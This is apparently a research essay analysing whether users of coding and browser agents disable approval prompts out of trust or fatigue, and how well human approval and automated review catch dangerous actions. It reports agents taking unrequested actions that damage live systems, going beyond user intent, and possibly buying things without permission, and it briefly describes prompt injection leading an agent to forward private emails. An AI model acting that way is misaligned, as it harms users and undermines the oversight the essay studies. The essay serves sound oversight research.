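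Short turns alone don't show that users give agents less autonomy than they could handle, because many requests are small. Renaming a variable takes a few seconds however much freedom the agent has. Showing that users are holding agents back would require evidence that longer delegation produces results at least as good on similar work.

Jellyfish Research found much the same mix of new features, fixes and other work in long and short turns, so the longest runs don't seem to be a special kind of job. Turns above the 99.9th percentile produced about 20 times as many commits and 11 times as many merged pull requests as turns below the 90th, and Jellyfish concluded that long-running agents are more productive. But by its percentiles, the longest turns lasted at least 23 times as long on average, so they produced less per minute. The lower rate may not matter to a user who does something else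 in the meantime, but the comparison doesn't show that people with short turns would get better results from longer ones.

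## Do users switch off approval out of trust or fatigue?

The length of a turn doesn't show whether the user approved every action in it or none. Permission settings are a better guide, and by early 2026 many Claude Code users had stopped approving actions one by one. Anthropic has offered two explanations. In February, it saw "a steady accumulation of trust" in its usage data. A month later, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

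If users switch off approval because they trust agents, they would likely give them more autonomy as models improve and less when agents fail. If users are tired of prompts, they would switch off approval even if agents never improved, and a company could slow the move to auto-approval by prompting less often.

Trust and fatigue also predict different habits. If users switch off approval out of trust, they should start with the actions the agent handles well, keep reading the other prompts, and tighten approval again after a bad experience. If they do it out of fatigue, they should read less carefully as the prompts add up and pick whichever setting removes the most of them, even with an agent they have doubts about. A rise in auto-approval with experience doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because every session adds to both the successes a user has seen and the prompts they have answered.

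### Auto-approval and experience

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, rising gradually to over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. The figures cover interactive sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Approval prompts were on by default at the time, so users had to turn them off. Anthropic noted that some may have been adjusting the product to their preferences as they got to know it.

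The rise could come from users changing their habits or from cautious users dropping out. Suppose 100 people sign up, and 20 always use auto-approval while 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users quit before their 750th session and everyone else stays, 20 of the remaining 50 use auto-approval, so the share rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing a setting.

Users may be missing at 750 sessions because they dropped out or because they hadn't had time to get that far. Anthropic published the study in February, so a user who signed up in late September had about five months to reach 750, which takes about five sessions a day, weekends included. Few people work at that pace. Auto-approval probably makes it easier, since someone who doesn't have to answer prompts can start another session while the first one runs. Some users may therefore have reached 750 sessions because they used auto-approval,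 rather than the other way round. Those who reached 750 also did so late in the period, when better models were available than in their first weeks.

Anthropic could settle much of this by looking at the first 50 sessions of every user who reached 750. If they already used auto-approval in about 40% of those early sessions, the rise comes from which users stayed. If they used it in about 20%, they changed their habits. The comparison still wouldn't show whether they changed because they had come to trust the agent or because they were tired of the prompts.

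### What a 97% approval rate can show

The approval rate is Anthropic's most quoted evidence of fatigue. In March, Anthropic wrote that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. That would mean refusals fell from 7% to 3% in five months, but Anthropic didn't explain how it counted either figure, and the people answering prompts had changed. By August, some users had moved to automated review, and others had written rules that let routine commands run without a prompt. Neither figure includes answers from people who had switched prompts off altogether, although we want to know their reasons.

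A high approval rate is also what we'd expect if most requests are harmless. If users refuse only requests that deserve it, then

refusal rate = share of requests that deserve refusal × share of those that the user catches

A 3% refusal rate could equally come from a careful user who catches every bad request when 3% are bad, or a careless user who catches a tenth of them when 30% are bad. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks such a high approval rate suggests that many users approve by reflex.

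Models that review actions in the user's place refuse even less often. In OpenAI's own example, its reviewing model refused seven of 720 requests, or about 1%. That low rate doesn't mean the model wasn't reading the requests. The comparison with users is rough because the products and requests differ, but it shows that a refusal rate is a poor measure of attention.

Anthropic's better argument is that users refuse 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. People evidently don't approve everything put in front of them. However, a plan contains many choices, and refusing it is a natural way to ask for changes. If a user objects to each choice with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, the chance of objecting to at least one of *n* choices is

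1 − 0.97^*n*

which reaches 39% at about 16 choices. A detailed plan could easily contain that many. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore doesn't require users to read plans any more carefully than they read prompts, although they probably do.

### Settings files in June 2026

Many users change their settings to avoid prompts, and fatigue looks like a more plausible reason for this than trust. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand by June 2026. Of all users, 62% had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

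Many of the allow rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which it considers much the same in practice. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; otherwise, about half did.

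Someone who trusted Claude to run tests could have allowed only the test command. A rule for all Python commands allows much more, and Anthropic wrote in March that many users set up such rules for convenience. But some of them may not have realised how much they were allowing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script that could contain any code.

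In 80 of those reports, the user had let actions go ahead without prompts, and in 31 the user had approved an action from a prompt that didn't make the action's effects clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that prompts which are both excessive and uninformative drive users to always allow actions. Uninformative prompts are a separate problem from fatigue, because even a rested user who reads every word of an opaque command may be unable to tell what it does, and has little reason to keep reading. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often any of this happens.

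The three headline figures from June also measure different things. The 25% is a share of sessions and describes current behaviour. The 62% includes anyone who has ever done one of two things, so a person who tried bypass mode once on a throwaway project is counted from then on. Allow rules tend to accumulate, since a rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it.

The share of users with an allow rule was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. At that rate it would go from 49.5% to 100% in about 50 weeks, so growth has to slow within a year whatever users think of agents. A plateau would therefore not show that users had stopped giving agents more autonomy. Users who already have a rule could add broader ones or move to bypass mode without changing the share. Growth may also have slowed since August because people who start in automated review see fewer prompts and have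 less need for rules.

### The experiment with a dangerous command

None of these figures show whether users would notice a dangerous request. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being tested. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with its automated review's decisions on the same commands, and used the result as part of its case for changing the default.

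| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check stopped 89%. If either one could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the ones the check missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

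If ordinary users caught dangerous commands as rarely as these testers did, and refused nothing else, about 22% of all requests would have to be dangerous to produce the 3% refusal rate (0.03 / 0.136). That is implausibly high, so most refusals in ordinary use probably have other causes, such as an agent misunderstanding the task or doing it in a way the user dislikes.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. This is the most direct evidence of fatigue in any of Anthropic's data. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they are more likely to have passed 50 when the dangerous command appears. Placing that command at random for each tester would remove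 most of this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor placed it.

Even taken at face value, the decline explains little of the overall failure. If all 1,053 testers had refused at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and about 874 would still have got through. Most testers who had seen few prompts approved the command, and the session can't have worn them out, although some may have got into the habit of approving in their previous work.

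Trust could also produce some of the decline. Suppose a tester starts out with no idea how common dangerous requests are, and treats every possible rate as equally likely. After *n* harmless requests, the probability that the next one is dangerous is

1 / (*n* + 2)

This probability is about 14% after five harmless requests and 2% after 50. A sensible person would pay less attention as it fell, even without being tired. So the decline from 17% to 5% is consistent with users correctly learning that prompts are almost always harmless.

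### How far the result carries over

The testers had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects and a command that deletes everything does little harm in an environment built for a study. Users seem to take this into account. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners what makes them more willing to grant permission, and 82% of the 107 who answered chose a controlled or isolated environment. Some of the testers may therefore have noticed the dangerous command and approved it anyway. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which normally makes people more careful.

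Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An unrequested action serious enough to damage a live system appeared in 6.3% of the sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under automated review. These users had their own work at stake, which answers part of the objection. But they or their administrators had chosen the permission mode. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurred across all sessions in each mode.

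A more basic limit is that the experiment measured how people review on average, so it can't show how well someone who reads and understands every command would do. Anthropic made this distinction in March, after testing an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic called the check a substantial improvement for people in bypass mode and "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. The size of the second group is unknown, but judging by the 13.6%, it is probably small.

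People can catch many more bad actions when the prompts are few and clear. In Yan's experiment with non-programmers, participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those that went beyond the assigned task. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and participants should have refused seven of the 18. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, reviewed dozens of shell commands, only one of which was dangerous.

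The 60% also depends heavily on which actions count as going too far. Of the 34 participants in that group, 30 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Many people may have approved the call because they thought it was a good idea. That kind of preference can't explain approving a shell command that wipes a disk, so the true difference in attention between the two groups may be larger or smaller than the gap between 60% and 14%.

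### Habituation to security warnings

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in computer security for years, called habituation. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues define it as a "decreased response to a repeated warning" in *A Longitudinal fMRI Study of Habituation and Polymorphic Warnings*. Earlier studies had looked only at single sessions, so the team scanned people's brains while showing them warnings over a five-day working week. According to BYU Marriott's *Paying Attention to Notifications*, the team also ran a three-week field study, in which people heeded privacy permission warnings less and less during ordinary use.

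Ordinary fatigue is a loss of energy or patience that a break restores, whereas a person habituated to approval prompts has stopped noticing them and may be wide awake. Much of what Anthropic calls approval fatigue looks more like habituation, which would help explain why testers missed so many dangerous commands early on. If they had used coding agents before, they could have stopped noticing the prompts months earlier.

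Habituation also spreads between messages that look alike. People who have learned to dismiss ordinary notifications pay less attention to a security warning in the same style, even one they have never seen before. A coding agent's prompts are an extreme case, because requests to run a test and to delete a folder appear in nearly the same box, and the user has just approved a long series of test requests. Plans look different and come up less often, which may partly explain why users refuse so many more of them. The number of choices in each plan may also contribute.

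The same research suggests some remedies. Vance and colleagues found that people habituate more slowly when a warning keeps changing its appearance. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested dialogs that drew attention to the most important information, in some cases by temporarily blocking the dangerous option. Either idea could work for the rare prompt that needs real thought. Using them on every prompt would slow programmers down considerably, and anyone who minds that can turn prompts off. Web browser users see far fewer security warnings than programmers see permission prompts, and usually can't turn them off so easily.

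### What developers say about their reasons

Developers' accounts support both explanations. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 before running their survey. One said that reading each request and approving it by hand "really is exhausting". Another complained about having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the purpose of working faster. But two others had become more willing to grant permissions as they gained experience with particular agents or models, which fits the trust explanation.

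In the survey, 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, 21% said they approved requests by default, and 48% said they read requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues think the 34% is probably too low, since people tend to overestimate how careful they are. A larger share, 57%, said they were more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor. That doesn't make trust the more common reason, because these people were saying what would sway them, not reporting a change they had noticed in themselves.

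The respondents distinguished between kinds of request, as we'd expect of people acting on trust. Almost all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. More than half would never let an agent run commands with full administrator rights. These answers are hard to reconcile with the allow rules in Claude Code's settings files, which let a Python script write or delete without asking. People may be less careful than they say, or may not realize that a rule allowing Python also allows deletions they would refuse. The respondents are also a different group from the users with those settings files, and Salerno and colleagues recruited them partly through professional contacts and online forums.

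Developers who are careless about prompts don't seem to be careless in their work generally. Wu and colleagues found that among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. These developers may feel that the code review will catch any mistake, and for file edits it often will. But it won't catch a command that has already sent a password somewhere, because that doesn't appear in the code.

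Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This seems to count against the trust explanation, since bad news about agents should make people more careful. But heavy users may simply hear about more incidents and also face more prompts. The study also found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without close review, which fits both trust and fatigue.

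### Separating the two

The best way to tell trust from fatigue would be to change the number of approval prompts without changing the agent. Sandboxes do roughly this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that letting commands run inside a sandbox without approval cuts prompts in Claude Code by 84%. If fatigue drives people to bypass mode, sandbox users should choose that mode less often than equally experienced users of the same model without a sandbox. If trust drives them, the sandbox should make little difference.

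People who turn the sandbox on are probably more cautious to begin with, so comparing them with people who don't would be misleading. A company would have to assign the sandbox at random. It could also track what happened just before each person switched approval prompts off. People would do this in the middle of sessions with many prompts if they were fatigued, and after a series of tasks that went well if they had come to trust the agent. No company appears to have published results from either kind of study.

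Showing fewer prompts might persuade more users to leave them on, but users would still have to read them and wouldn't necessarily review them better. In Yan's experiment, people who saw all 18 prompts approved 40% of the actions that went too far, while people who saw only ten, because a model had handled the rest, approved 46%. Sessions that short can't have tired anyone much. In Anthropic's experiment, even the testers who had seen few prompts caught only about one dangerous command in six.

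## Does auto-approval mean less oversight or a different kind?

People who switch off approval prompts, whether from trust or fatigue, may still supervise the agent in other ways. Anthropic argued in February that experienced Claude Code users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, while new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to stop it halfway. The main evidence is that both auto-approval and interruptions become more common with experience. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

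Anthropic also concluded that policy should not require people to approve every action, because such a requirement adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It argued that what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

### How many checks an interruption replaces

Users approve single actions but interrupt whole turns, so the two kinds of oversight are measured in different units. If a turn has ten actions that each need approval, a user who approves by hand makes ten checks. At a 9% interruption rate, a user intervenes about once every eleven turns, or once every 110 actions.

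A prompt stops an action only when the user refuses, so it's fairer to compare interruptions with refusals. At the 3% refusal rate that Anthropic reported in August, a user would refuse about 30 actions in 100 of these turns. An experienced user interrupts nine, four more than a new user, so four extra interruptions replace about 30 refusals. The real gap is smaller, because agents can read files and take some other actions without a prompt, and one interruption can prevent a series of bad actions. But even if only a third of the actions needed approval, the four extra interruptions would replace about ten refusals.

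It's also doubtful that the move to auto-approval explains the rise in interruptions. Auto-approval grew from about 20% of sessions among new users to about 40% among the most experienced. Let *a* be the interruption rate with auto-approval and *m* the rate without it. If neither rate changes with experience, and sessions have the same number of turns, then

0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5%

0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9%

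The solution is an interruption rate of 21% with auto-approval (*a*) and 1% without it (*m*), a 21-fold difference. That is hard to believe, especially since Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in only 4.5% of turns in their sessions from public projects. More likely, experienced users interrupt more often whichever setting they use.

They may be watching more attentively, as Anthropic suggests, or they may take on harder tasks that need more human input, which it also mentions. Longer turns would have the same effect, because they leave more time to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption in any given minute stays the same, the chance that a user interrupts a turn *k* times as long is

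1 − 0.95^*k*

which reaches 9% when *k* is about 1.8. So turns that last nearly twice as long would produce the whole rise, with no change in how closely anyone watches.

Users often interrupt Claude for reasons other than to correct it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

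### Corrections after the agent has stopped

Users correct agents far more often after a turn than during it. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7% of turns, for instance by correcting it or reporting that something didn't work, which is about ten times the rate of interruptions. This is consistent with a different kind of oversight, one that interruption rates don't measure. Correcting the agent afterward works for code, which it can rewrite, but is too late for a command that has already deleted a database.

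Human interventions among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is compatible with interruptions rising with experience, because the two figures almost certainly count different things. At a 9% interruption rate, 3.3 interruptions would take about 37 turns, but a typical session in Anthropic's later study of outside users had about four turns. The internal figure therefore probably includes ordinary follow-up messages.

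The drop doesn't show that the staff paid less attention, because better models may have left them less to correct. But if people generally replaced approvals with more frequent intervention, we would expect interventions per session to rise, or at least hold steady, as they gave the agent more autonomy.

### When the agent stops to ask

Sometimes the agent stops to ask the user a question. In 500,000 interactive sessions, Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more as tasks got harder, but Claude's questions increased faster and were more frequent than interruptions. Anthropic considers these questions an important kind of oversight because they let the user decide when the agent is unsure.

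The reasons for stopping make this somewhat less impressive. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35% of stops and asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%, both of which give the user a real decision. But 21% of stops were to gather test results or other diagnostic information, and 12% were to request passwords or access that Claude needed to continue. Only 11% were to ask for approval before an action. An agent that is confidently wrong also has no reason to ask, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

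Baumann and colleagues write that agents "rarely stop to ask users for clarification". This is mostly compatible with the finding that Claude asks questions more often than users interrupt it. Users interrupt fewer than one turn in ten, so Claude can ask more often than that and still finish most turns without a question. Baumann and colleagues' data also include agents from other companies.

Anthropic's figures predate its automated review, which removes most approval prompts and also discourages clarifying questions. The company doesn't appear to have published clarification rates since making automated review the default, so it's unclear how many fewer questions users now get.

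### Human involvement on complex tasks

Humans are less involved in the tool calls of outside companies' agents when the task is harder. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on minimal tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. It attributes this partly to the difficulty of approving every step as the steps multiply. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence.

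Both percentages are upper bounds on the involvement visible in the transcripts. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes saw a person where there was none. A transcript may, for example, contain a customer's message that the agent is only moderating. If Claude makes this mistake in a share *e* of the calls with no one involved, then

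true share = (reported share − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

If *e* were 20%, the true shares would be about 84% and 59%, and the gap would widen from 20 points to 25. The gap would disappear only if Claude made the mistake in about 60% of the simple calls that involve no one and in none of the complex ones. So human involvement probably falls as tasks get harder, though the exact levels are uncertain.

This is evidence against the idea that people simply exchange one kind of oversight for another. The measure covers any form of involvement, so it should still count a user who stops approving actions and starts redirecting the agent. However, the transcript may not show oversight by users who only watch the agent or who check the finished work in other software.

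### Watching without intervening

Approvals and interruptions don't measure attention. Someone who reads everything the agent does and finds nothing wrong leaves the same log as someone who isn't watching. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but logs can't show how closely they watched.

Few people seem to follow everything an agent does. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), users of an experimental tool for following coding agents typically started from an overview of the task and then looked up the part they had a question about. Some cared mainly about the final outcome. One participant liked being able to ask about the agent's progress "without having to stop it", a form of oversight that a count of interruptions would not include.

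*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice an agent's mistakes when nothing draws attention to them. The 36 participants each completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the available checks but contained a hidden defect, such as failing in an unusual case. Participants were warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

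Careful oversight mostly looked like inactivity. Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, but they typed and moved the mouse no faster or slower. They also spent nearly twice as long on the task, though some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the defect.

People who often delegated work to AI were no better at finding the defects than those who didn't. Programming skill did seem to matter, as beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The first result fits poorly with Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users have better instincts for when to intervene. But the study had only 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience with agents, and they were reviewing code rather than watching an agent run commands.

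Seeing an agent make a mistake may make users more careful only briefly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. These samples are small, but a user whose agent usually succeeds would rarely get such a reminder.

### Do people check more closely elsewhere?

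Developers can also supervise an agent before it starts and after it finishes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study, found that oversight begins during configuration and planning and continues through verification. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, most of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about oversight used more than one approach: 69% interrupted or redirected agents, 52% checked the result at the end, 50% set limits in advance, and 40% let agents run with little active monitoring.

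Seventy-four people said they interrupted agents and 43 said they let them run, so at least ten did both. How closely they supervise seems to depend on the job. Seventy percent supervised more closely when the work was important or risky, and 32% stepped back after an agent had proved reliable. Asked about permission requests, 64% said they looked more carefully at unexpected ones, and 31% were more careful at work than on personal projects. Time pressure made people less careful. One interviewee said of a three-hour deadline, "I'm not going to read anything".

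These answers are the best evidence that auto-approval means a different kind of oversight, because they describe people who save their attention for the work that needs it most. But they are self-reports, and people may not check risky work as closely as they say they do.

Wu and colleagues didn't find that developers who gave agents more autonomy were more careful elsewhere, as we would expect if people made up for fewer approvals with other checks. They compared the autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities with how often the same developers approved each of seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, more autonomy went with less scrutiny, though the correlations were modest, between 0.16 and 0.43. Developers who gave more autonomy also weren't significantly more likely to use any of the safeguards in the survey.

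In the survey, 61% of careful code reviewers often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference could be chance, but the survey is too small to rule out a real effect. The data are compatible with careful reviewers having anywhere from less than half the odds of doing this to about 40% higher odds than the others. Inspecting the exact changes to the code did seem to matter, as developers who did so were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without looking closely, including destructive commands and reading secrets.

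Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did. A log is often the only way to find out afterwards that an agent ran a harmful command. Practitioners do seem to want better records, as 58% in Salerno and colleagues' survey asked for persistent information or audit logs. One of their interviewees found single permission requests easy to understand but no longer knew what the agent was doing once permissions were bypassed. For that person, switching off the prompts made the agent's work harder to follow.

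### Three ways to supervise the same agent

Yan's experiment with non-programmers allows a more direct comparison, because everyone supervised the same 18 actions. Some participants approved every action, some set their own rules, and some had automated review. In the automated-review group, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task.

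| | Approving every action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent supervising, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules got the weakest protection. After adjustment, their block rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action, with a margin of error of 12 points. The difference from automated review was smaller and no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

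The rules allowed few excessive actions because most required the assistant to ask first. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133, including some they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Yan couldn't determine why this group approved so much more than the others. Writing rules may have made participants feel they had already made the important decisions.

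Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. This result and the misplaced confidence that Dissanayake and colleagues found are reasons to be cautious about surveys in which developers say they supervise their agents well.

The experiment is less informative about automated review in Claude Code, because Yan's reviewing model referred every doubtful action to a person, while Claude Code's usually blocks the action and lets the agent try another approach. The participants also had nothing of their own at stake.

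### Serious harm under each permission mode

Less human oversight doesn't necessarily increase harm if the reviewing model catches more than the person did. That would fit Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, in which a model found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under automated review. The rate was lower under automated review at every severity level the company tested.

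But flagged sessions aren't a random sample, and the safety systems may flag the two modes at different rates. To find how often serious harm occurs per session, we would need

share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with serious harm

plus whatever harm the safety systems missed. Say they flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones. Out of 100,000 sessions in each mode, they would flag 1,000 manual sessions, of which 63 contain serious harm, and 3,000 automated ones, of which 72 do. Automated review would then have the worse record, even though its percentage is much lower. The order reverses whenever the systems flag automated sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

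Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates, and they could differ in either direction. Agents may run longer under automated review and take more actions, any of which could raise a flag. If attempts blocked by the reviewing model also raise flags, automated review will have many flagged sessions in which nothing bad happened, which would lower the percentage in which something did. But an agent steered away from risky actions may raise fewer flags overall.

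The manual sessions may also include many actions that nobody reviewed because they matched very broad allow rules that automated review ignores. Some of the gap between 6.3% and 2.4% could come from these rules rather than from people who read a prompt and made the wrong decision.

The grading could also favour automated review, because if the grading model and the reviewing model tend to misjudge the same actions, the grader will often miss the harm that the reviewer let through. Graders would also need to look at a random sample of all sessions, without knowing the permission mode, and count harm per hour of agent work as well as per session. Until someone does that, I think automated review plausibly prevents more serious harm than the way most people approve actions by hand, but I wouldn't read the figures of 6.3% and 2.4% as the risk of using either mode.

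## Does the pattern hold in browsers and other office work?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from programming, where users have unusually good ways to check and undo an agent's work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind OpenAI's Codex figures, describes software as a field where AI output is "comparatively easy to verify". A programmer can test a change, compare it line by line with the old version, and restore the old version if something is wrong. Emails and payments are harder to undo, because nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it, and a payment may be recoverable only if the seller agrees.

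If people auto-approve coding agents' actions because they can undo mistakes, auto-approval should spread slowly to email and shopping, where mistakes are harder to undo. If fatigue or default settings drive it, it could spread there as fast as it did in coding.

Coding and other work differ only in degree. Deploying faulty code can harm customers within seconds, while much of what people do in a browser is only reading. But a browser agent often works in the user's signed-in accounts, and it reads pages that strangers wrote. Some of those pages may contain a prompt injection, text that tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions, such as forwarding the user's private emails. Permission prompts in a browser therefore have to protect users from attackers as well as from the agent's mistakes.

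### How browser agents ask for consent

A coding agent's harness can hold each shell command for approval, and its text shows at least roughly what will run. Most of a browser agent's actions are clicks and keystrokes, and a click on "Continue" may open another page or place an order. Asking users to approve every click would be tedious and often uninformative, so companies tend to ask for consent once per website, once per plan, or only before steps that the model flags as risky.

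The table gives the rules from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The row for Comet, Perplexity's browser, draws on ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*.

| Agent and date of the rules | Consent to start or to open a site | Purchases | Messages | Setting with the fewest prompts |
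|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, August 2026 | Usually none by default in the newer side panel, where a model reviews each action | Prohibited | No separate rule | "Skip all approvals" |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, November 2026 | For each new website by default | User confirms | User confirms if the action is hard to reverse | "Always allow", for website access only |
| Gemini in Chrome, August 2026 | For each plan | User completes the payment | User confirms | None listed |
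| Comet, November 2025 | For one task or permanently, as the user chooses | User confirms | No separate rule reported | Acting automatically |

Anthropic's rules are stricter about spending money than about sending messages. They prohibit Claude, in every mode, from making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting things, including emails. They don't prohibit sending an email or list it among the actions that always need the user's explicit permission, so under automated review Claude can send one without asking if the reviewing model doesn't flag it as unsafe. Anthropic advises users to supervise closely, or switch to manual approval, when Claude sends messages in their name.

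The rules for Anthropic's bypass mode are less clear. Anthropic says Claude "doesn't pause to ask" in that mode, but it also requires Claude to get explicit permission in every mode before entering sensitive information or granting another service access to an account. A user who read only the mode's description might expect fewer prompts than they get.

OpenAI separates access to a website from consent to important actions. If a user chooses "Always allow", ChatGPT can open any site but should still ask them to confirm before it books a flight. A future figure for "Always allow" users therefore wouldn't be comparable with Anthropic's figure for bypass mode in Claude Code.

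These confirmations depend partly on the model detecting that its next action is important. OpenAI says ChatGPT is "designed to request confirmation", and Google says Gemini "aims to ask". Google also warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and holds the user responsible for the result.

### Changes since 2025

Only some browser agents have moved towards fewer permission prompts. Anthropic has come closest to repeating what it did in Claude Code. In Anthropic's first pilot, with 1,000 users in 2025, Claude asked before purchasing, publishing or sharing personal data, according to Tech2Geek's *Claude for Chrome*. By March 2026, Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude in Chrome* explained that users could approve a plan and let Claude carry out the whole job within that plan. By the end of August, automated review was the default in the newer side panel, about two months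 before Anthropic announced the same default for most of its apps.

The newer panel also lacks the option of approving a plan. In the older panel, manual approval meant approving a plan once and then confirming only sensitive steps. In the newer one, it means Claude asks before each action, unless the user has allowed everything on that website. The extra interruptions make automated review more attractive, even to people who would have been happy approving a plan.

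In the April 2026 version of Google's rules, Gemini began a task as soon as the user submitted it, but by late August the user first had to review a plan and click "Start Task". Gemini Spark, another Google agent, also requires the user's confirmation before every task that involves browsing.

Perplexity became more cautious too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, gave Perplexity's Comet its highest autonomy rating because it kept going without approval once a user had started it. But TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs* reported that an update in late 2025 made Comet ask before acting in the browser. It now also pauses before logins and purchases. The index came out in February 2026, but its rating seems to describe the earlier version.

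At companies that use Comet, an administrator decides whether employees get an "Always Allow" option or must consent case by case, according to Morales in *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*. The administrator can also make specific websites read-only, so the agent can look up a customer's record but not change it.

OpenAI's rule about important actions has hardly changed, but its agent can now do more while nobody is watching. In October 2025 the company launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. Willison, a programmer who copied the rules at the time, recorded that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to ask before many important actions. On sensitive sites such as those of banks, the agent also paused to check that the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. OpenAI's cloud browser runs on the company's own computers and can keep working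 after the user has closed their laptop. The current rules for the cloud browser don't require the user to watch.

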